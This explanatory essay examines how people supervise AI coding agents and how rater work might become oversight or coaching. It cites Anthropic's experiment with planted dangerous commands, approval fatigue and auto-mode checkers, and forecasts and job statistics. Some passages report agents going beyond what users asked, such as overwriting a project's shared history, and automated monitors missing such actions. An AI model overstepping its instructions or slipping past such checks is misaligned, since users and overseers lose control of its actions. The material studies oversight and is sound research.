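Claims that people approve more than 90 per cent of what an agent asks to do trace back to Anthropic's own data. Its article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission requests, and a later one, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97 per cent.

Either figure could mean that the agent's requests are nearly always sensible, or that people have stopped reading them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are bad. A careful user who refuses only those 30 approves 97 per cent. A user who refuses 30 at random without reading them has the same approval rate, but on average stops only about one bad request and lets the other 29 through.

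Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the whole job in ordinary language, and it comes up far less often than the dozens or hundreds of permission requests a programmer may get in a day. But people can reject a plan for many reasons, including a change of mind about what they want, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they caught.

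By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had also either used a setting that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. These users may have good reasons to trust the agent, but they can't catch a mistake at the approval stage if the agent no longer asks for approval.

### Testing whether people notice a dangerous command

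Researchers can test whether people approve requests because the proposals are good or because they aren't checking carefully by including a request known to be bad, like a gold question in labelling work. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on a coding project in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

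The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Auto mode, an automatic checker that uses a separate model to review each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Testers refused | Testers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed.

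The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as requests accumulated. They refused about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. The testers may have grown bored, or they may have come to expect harmless requests after seeing so many.

The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a result that supports fewer interruptions. Still, programmers at work would have to be several times more careful than the testers to close the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent.

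Anthropic's data from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of this gap. The judgements of harm also came from a model.

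### Why people rely too much on automation

Researchers knew about this problem long before AI agents. Shi and DiFranzo cite a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, which describes how people misjudge when to rely on automation and so use it too much or too little. They also cite 2021 work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which people accepted an AI recommendation when checking it took more effort than trusting it. A person supervising an agent can approve a command with one click but may have to read several files to understand it.

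Governments have often relied on human oversight without testing it. In 2022, the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies also make the problem worse by reassuring the public about faulty algorithms and letting agencies and vendors shift blame to the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to submit that evidence to public review.

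His review was about algorithms that help officials make decisions, not agents that carry out long tasks. Agents make some of the same difficulties worse. An official who sees a risk score knows which decision it concerns, but an agent may have taken hundreds of steps before its supervisor looks. The supervisor often sees only a summary, which can leave out the step that mattered. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the same system may have done the work, checked it and written the explanation. Models are also becoming harder to monitor as they become more capable.

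Repeated approval is the form of supervision with the worst results, because people must stay alert for a rare event while trying to do something else. There is some reason to expect them to do better at reviewing plans, where they know what they want, and at making corrections that draw on information the agent doesn't have. But no comparable experiment has measured how many supervisors find faults planted in plans or in the results of long tasks. OpenAI's high intervention rate shows that people step in, but not whether they do so at the right moments.

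### Software takes over the approvals

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. In this mode, the agent takes safe actions without asking for permission. If a checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking permission for each action.

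The checker makes mistakes too. In tests, an earlier version blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that Anthropic staff were using, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the missed cases that the company examined, the checker had detected the danger but incorrectly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, if a user asked an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change and the agent tried to overwrite the project's shared history, the checker could treat the request as permission.

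The person who made the request would be a better judge if they were paying attention. Anthropic acknowledged in the same article that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

This resembles what happened to raters when AI feedback arrived. Software takes over the repetitive judgements, while people write the rules and handle unclear cases. Companies that use auto mode can specify which systems are trusted and which actions are never allowed. Models that criticise finished work could also take over some of the final checking.

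The change leaves supervisors with fewer but larger decisions. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished work. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, leaves research agents running overnight and reviews their work the next morning. At both companies, people mainly judge results, so an error that automatic checks miss may go unnoticed until the review.

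### How close supervisors come to coaching

People who supervise agents meet more of the conditions for a coaching role than most raters do. They usually set the goal, and they can reject a plan or tell the agent what counts as finished. They can also stop or redirect the agent, which hardly any rater can do with a model in training. This authority helps much less if they don't notice a problem in time, and most of Anthropic's testers didn't.

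People who supervise AI agents explain errors only some of the time. Pressing "reject", like a preference comparison, gives the agent no reason. A programmer who interrupts to say that the agent is editing an outdated file does explain the mistake, and about a third of interruptions to Claude Code were to give corrections or missing information of this kind. Most such explanations are about the current task. They may affect later models if the user has agreed to let the developer train on the conversation, but the user can't tell whether a particular correction made any difference.

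Many supervisors also use the same agent for months. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, far more than Katya had with the model she trained for two days. Supervisors can see whether a rule they wrote last week has worked. But the developer may replace the underlying model at any time, so a change in the agent's behaviour could be due to the new model rather than their coaching.

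For most of these people, supervision is part of another job. OpenAI's researchers supervise agents to do research, and Adobe's engineers do so to keep the company's web pages accurate. Their employers hired them for their knowledge of that work, and they would probably be poor supervisors without it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were the only group here that a vendor recruited to work with an agent for a study. They could refuse a command, but the project was not theirs and they had no continuing responsibility for the agent's behavior.

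## Forecasts that raters will become coaches, 2013–2026

Researchers proposed better careers for raters long before ChatGPT. In 2013, eight researchers asked whether online crowd work could become a job they would want their children to do. Since then, an investor, two marketing academics and a labelling company have also predicted a larger role for human judgement, though they had very different jobs in mind.

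### A career ladder for crowdworkers

*The Future of Crowd Work* (Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, 2013) called crowd work "largely a dead-end job" and proposed a career ladder with four rungs: untrusted beginner, trusted worker, hourly contractor and employee. Trusted workers would write gold questions, test new tasks for mistakes and manage less experienced people. Requesters would benefit because they could give their best workers harder tasks.

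The researchers also wanted workers to be able to report exceptions, stop and restart a process, and modify the AI that assisted them. That degree of control comes close to a coaching role. But when the researchers asked roughly 100 experienced Mechanical Turk workers to comment on twelve areas of research, training AI excited the workers least. Kittur and colleagues thought this might be reasonable, since the workers could end up training their replacements. One worker liked having no hierarchy, because "Anyone can be their own boss".

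One of the eight worked for oDesk, a freelance marketplace, and the group included people who had bought crowd work or worked for platforms. They stood to gain if the industry grew, but they warned that it might become exploitative and offered the ladder as a goal, not a prediction.

The 2013 proposal had one working example, a platform called MobileWorks that promoted good workers to management. Slides from Microsoft Research (2016) still listed "No advancement" among the features of crowd work, and named two exceptions, MobileWorks and the "Masters" status on Mechanical Turk. Masters was a badge that gave workers with good records access to more tasks but no authority over anyone. *Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?*, an opinion article by researchers in the field published in Communications of the ACM, looks back at the 2013 proposal and concludes that crowd work "has not changed much over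 the years".

One likely reason is that nobody had much incentive to pay for a career ladder. A requester who paid to train a worker would have been teaching skills that every other requester could use, and most requesters needed a worker for only a few minutes.

The same opinion article makes a new forecast that people will move from labelling data to auditing AI-produced labels, and eventually to observing while AI does both the labelling and the checking. Auditors would do less original work but carry more responsibility, so platforms would have to train them. Platforms would also have to change how they pay, because a yes-or-no check can take a long time. The last stage would leave people with very little to do, but according to the article, workers are still far from it.

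### Sama's plans for its own staff

Sama asked its labellers and machine-learning staff how their work would change, and published a list of future roles. The roles included red-teaming, correcting a model's labels, finding gaps in its training data, and checking whether photographs and speeches were authentic. In one example, a worker shown a blurred shape that could be either short or long would draw a box for each possibility and explain why both were reasonable. Workers who did this for the same model over several months would explain errors and learn where the model tended to fail, which would meet two of the conditions for coaching.

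Sama was selling its workers' services, so it had a reason to present them as experts who could adapt. Some of the staff sounded more worried, and wanted the company to start preparing labellers for other work and to move into new fields before its competitors did. The company did not say how many new jobs there would be or what they would pay.

Sama's later collapse is an unreliable test of this forecast. Meta ended its contract with the company less than two months after the newspaper reports about smart-glasses footage, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026), so AI may have had nothing to do with the job losses. Even so, Sama could promote labellers into better work only while clients were willing to buy that work.

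### Software that coaches people

The investor Gordon Ritter used the word "coaching" for almost the opposite arrangement, in which software coaches people. His firm, Emergence Capital, named the idea in 2017 and sets it out in *Coaching Networks*. For example, the software records how programmers write code and how their projects turn out. It looks for people who did unusually well and suggests their methods to others in the same situation. Each programmer can follow, change or ignore the advice. If someone ignores it and gets a better result, the software learns the new method and suggests it to others.

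Ritter's forecast hardly mentions raters. He expected AI to automate work with a fixed set of inputs and a clear right answer, such as data entry and transcription. He mentioned Mechanical Turk only as one way for a start-up to collect its first data.

Ritter (2026), in *I predicted AI's learning loop a decade ago*, argues that events have proved him right. His firm invests in companies that build these systems, and he admits "I have skin in it". His examples are companies such as McKinsey and EY, which have built AI tools around their employees' knowledge. These companies do use AI, but he gives no figures on whether their employees earn more or are more likely to keep their jobs.

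Programming has also developed differently from his example. He imagined software suggesting short pieces of code to an engineer, who would decide what to write. Agents now write much of the code and programmers correct them, which is closer to coaching AI than what he imagined.

Ritter now calls the records of such corrections "traces" and says they give a lasting advantage to the company that captures them. This is a change of emphasis from 2016, when his firm expected the software's users to benefit most, ahead of managers, according to Emergence Capital's *The Thesis That Waited A Decade* (2026). If the employer owns the traces, employees who correct the system every day may be making it easier for the company to do without them.

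### The last human job

In 2023 Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar, who teach at King's Business School in London, predicted that AI would eventually replace every job and that "human feedback provider" would be the last to go. In *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, published in Scientific American, they argue that AI can't do everything for people until it fully understands what they want. They reason that once it does, no task will need a person, so helping it understand must be the last job.

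Neither author has an obvious financial interest in the forecast, but it is not encouraging for raters. In the article's example, AI works out exactly how much salt a person should have in each mouthful by running experiments on people, possibly in simulated realities. Someone who eats the food and reacts is closer to a research subject than to a coach, because they don't set the standard or explain what went wrong.

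The last job to disappear may also be rare or poorly paid. Each person knows their own wishes best, and people already give feedback about them for free whenever they tell a chatbot that it has misunderstood them. AI has taken over much of the paid work of comparing answers, while most other occupations have continued. Tuncdogan and Acar could reply that they meant feedback about people's own desires, not judgements made for a client. That would answer this objection, but their argument would no longer be a forecast about raters.

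### Why human checking might become valuable

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a more detailed case for human work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can. The economists divide work by whether its quality can be measured. AI agents do the measurable work cheaply, while people decide what to aim for and check whatever a measurement would miss. The economists wrote the paper this way too, thanking four chatbots for help with the manuscript and describing their own contribution as "intent and verification". The economics blog Noahpinion also links people's future work to verification, citing the large volume of AI output of doubtful quality.

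The model combines the two kinds of work like this:

effective labour = (human direction and checking)^(1−α) × (measurable work)^α

human direction and checking = experience × hours

measurable work = human hours + verifiable share × agents' work

α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much measurable work matters. If α is 0.5, the economy might start with one unit each of measurable work and human checking. If agents then raise measurable work to 100 units while human checking stays at one, effective labour rises only to 10. Doubling human checking would now add 4.1 units, compared with 0.4 at the start, so people's judgement has become ten times as valuable because measurable work is so plentiful.

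Much of this result comes from the form of the equation. If human direction and checking fell to zero, output would be zero too, however good the agents were. The equation also gives human judgement a fixed share of labour income in a competitive market. Catalini and colleagues chose this equation as a simple starting point, so it can't be evidence that people will remain essential.

The model also makes a strong assumption about the "verifiable share". If agents do 200 units of work and people can afford to check 40 per cent of it, the model counts only 80 units and treats the other 120 as a drain on the economy. But an unchecked translation is still useful if it is right.

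Two costs determine which tasks agents do and which of those people check:

cost of automating = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost of checking = wage × time until the result is known ÷ experience

A programmer may learn within milliseconds that code doesn't run, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was worth backing. Experts can often predict the result from experience instead of waiting for it, but they charge more. Someone with three times a beginner's experience and four times the wage costs a third more per check.

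Companies use an agent when automating costs less than a person's wage, and they can afford a check when it costs less than their budget for one. This gives four possible outcomes:

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Automation is cheap | Agents do the work and people check it | Agents do the work and nobody checks it properly |
| Automation is expensive | People do the work and others can check it | People do the work and others have to trust them |

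The economists worry most about the top right-hand case, because a company keeps the savings from using unchecked agents while its customers and the public bear some of the harm. So although checking is scarce and valuable in the model, companies may not hire enough people to do it. The economists want the law to make companies liable for the harm, so that they have a stronger reason to pay for checks.

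### Where future checkers would get their experience

People usually learn to recognise bad work by doing a lot of routine work first. A junior lawyer who has read several hundred leases is more likely to notice an odd clause in the next one. If agents read the leases, the law firm saves money now but may lack experienced lawyers in ten years. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop" and describe it with one equation:

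change in experience = δ × education^γ × (routine work + σ × practice)^(1−γ) − d × experience

Here δ is the speed of learning, γ is the importance of education, σ is how closely simulated practice resembles real work, and d is the rate at which skills fade. If γ is 0.5 and routine work falls from 40 per cent of a person's time to 10 per cent, experience eventually settles at half its old level. If the person spends all the freed time on simulated practice that is half as useful as real work, experience falls by only about a fifth. But routine work came with a wage, and somebody would have to pay for the practice.

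Some employment figures fit this account. The economists cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, while employment held steady or grew where they used it to assist workers. The study measured only employment, so it can't show whether these young people will be worse at checking AI later on.

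Evidence that experts lose their skills is weaker. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of experienced doctors who had begun using AI to look for growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a growth fell from 28.4 per cent before they began using it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients examined before and after differed in ways that could affect the result.

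In the model, experts who keep their jobs also face a problem, because every hour they spend checking adds to the knowledge available for training AI, which makes more of their work cheap to automate. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". The linguist whose project ran out of questions that the AI model got wrong was in much the same position, whether or not his own rubrics were responsible.

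### If AI does the checking too

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to try using AI to check AI. They think this will create false confidence, because the checker may have learned from similar data and have the same blind spots as the agent. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes. An AI checker that catches 90 per cent of them leaves ten. But if half of the mistakes come from shared blind spots and the checker misses all of those, it catches only 45 and leaves 55. A person who catches half of all the mistakes would leave 50, and the two together would leave about 28.

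The answer therefore depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes and how good the person is. In the Claude Code experiment, the AI checker caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and it would need very serious blind spots to lose that advantage. Judging whether a business plan is wise may be different, because a checker has no obvious danger to learn to recognise.

The model's definitions make this argument hard to settle. Once a computer can do a check, such as by running a test that code must pass, the economists count it as measurable work. Whatever AI can't check reliably therefore remains human work by definition. The economists accept that this human work shrinks as measurement improves, and the model includes no estimate of how many jobs will remain.

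Companies may also keep people for reasons other than accuracy. Catalini and colleagues expect some people to "underwrite" AI's work, which means accepting responsibility if it fails. A hospital might want a doctor's signature on a diagnosis even if the AI is right more often than the doctor. This could protect some jobs for a long time, but mainly those of people who already have a licence or a professional reputation.

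### How many reviewers companies would need

Suppose a reviewer takes six minutes to check each run, which is one complete task by an agent. In a 40-hour week, that person can check 400 runs. If their company later decides to review only one run in ten, the same person can cover 4,000. A company with 40,000 runs a week would then need ten reviewers instead of 100, and the number of runs would have to grow tenfold to keep all 100 employed.

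The remaining reviews will probably take longer, because automatic checks will have dealt with the easy cases. This saves some of the jobs:

| Share of runs reviewed | Minutes per review | Runs covered by one person each week | Growth in runs needed to keep the same number of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 400 | None |
| 1 in 10 | 6 | 4,000 | 10 times |
| 1 in 10 | 15 | 1,600 | 4 times |
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 16,000 | 40 times |

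Nobody can review carefully for 40 hours a week, so a real company would need more people in every row. The growth figures would stay the same if reviewers had the same number of useful hours throughout.

Tenfold growth is quite possible, given how quickly companies have taken up agents, but it is harder to say whether growth can outpace the fall in the share of tasks that people review. A better tool that cuts a review from six minutes to three would let companies check tasks that were previously too expensive to check, but it would also halve the human time needed for each task they already check.

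Some kinds of checking hardly increase as AI agents do more work. If about 2 per cent of an agent's runs are faulty and a company wants to measure that rate to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, it needs to review about 750 runs chosen at random. At six minutes each, that takes one person just under two weeks. The number to review is almost the same for 100,000 runs as for ten million. Companies will need many more reviewers only if they want people to catch individual mistakes, or if they have many different kinds of work to sample.

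### New job titles and old tasks

Job statistics could be read as evidence that coaching is already growing quickly. In *Teaching AI to think*, an article from the hiring company Deel, Cunningham (2026) reports that more than 70,000 people worked as "AI trainers" for over 600 organisations by the end of 2025. International hiring for the role on Deel's platform grew by 283 per cent that year, to almost four times its previous level.

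Cunningham writes that the job barely existed two years earlier, but describes it as labelling data, giving feedback on AI outputs and helping to refine how systems respond. People had been doing the first two for years under other names. Tarre (2026), in *AI trainer hiring surges as firms tap global talent*, reports that Deel's figures come from more than a million contracts at 37,000 companies. The companies are all Deel customers, so part of the growth could come from vendors moving their hiring to Deel.

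The pay figures also suggest that the title "AI trainer" covers several different jobs. In *Deel's 2025 State of Global Hiring Report* (Irish Tech News), 30 per cent of AI trainers earned $15 to $20 an hour for annotation, 19 per cent earned $50 to $75, and 6 per cent earned $100 or more for specialist knowledge. If those shares apply to all 70,000, about 4,200 people were in the top group. Some of them may coach a system over time, but a doctor who writes a single rubric would count too. In the United States, the median was $50 an hour for men and $30 for women, which the report attributes to their different specialisms.

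Broader counts are even less useful for this question. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites 1.3 million new AI-related roles, a figure that combines data annotators with AI engineers. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found that advertisements for "AI specialists" rose by 68.9 per cent between 2024 and 2025, compared with 8.6 per cent for all jobs. PwC defines these as jobs that need advanced skills such as machine learning, so their growth could leave most raters' work unchanged.

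Margondai and colleagues, reviewing research up to 2026, conclude that a shift towards setting goals, checking and oversight is visible in experiments but "barely visible in field labor-market data". Job titles could hide some of the change, since an accountant who now spends two hours a day correcting an agent is still counted as an accountant. Titles may also change when the work doesn't, as when someone who draws boxes around cars in images is renamed an AI trainer.

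### Who gets the coaching jobs

China has tried to create an official route from labelling to more skilled work. In 2020 its government added "AI trainer", a category that includes data annotators, to the national list of occupations. The skill standard that followed has five levels. Beginners collect and label data, while people at higher levels analyse what a business needs, help design systems and train colleagues. This resembles the ladder Kittur and colleagues wanted, with a certificate that workers can take to another employer.

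Certifying workers does not create jobs for them, though, and the number of people with the title is weak evidence about coaching unless the figures separate the levels. Most of the data workers Yang interviewed in China and Australia did ordinary labelling. The best test of the Chinese system would be to follow people who qualified at the lowest level and see how many were doing higher-level work a few years later, and at what pay.

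Elsewhere, the people whose work was closest to coaching, such as OpenAI's researchers, Adobe's engineers and the journalist Bettina Blass, mostly came to it from other professions. xAI's switch from generalist annotators to specialist tutors also favoured people with expertise in a particular field. MobileWorks did promote crowdworkers, but to manage other people rather than AI.

Many raters are also professionals. A former journalist like Katya might well be good at coaching a writing tool, but she would have difficulty proving it to an employer after a few short, confidential projects. By contrast, an engineer who has supervised an agent for a year at a known company can describe the system, the mistakes and the result.
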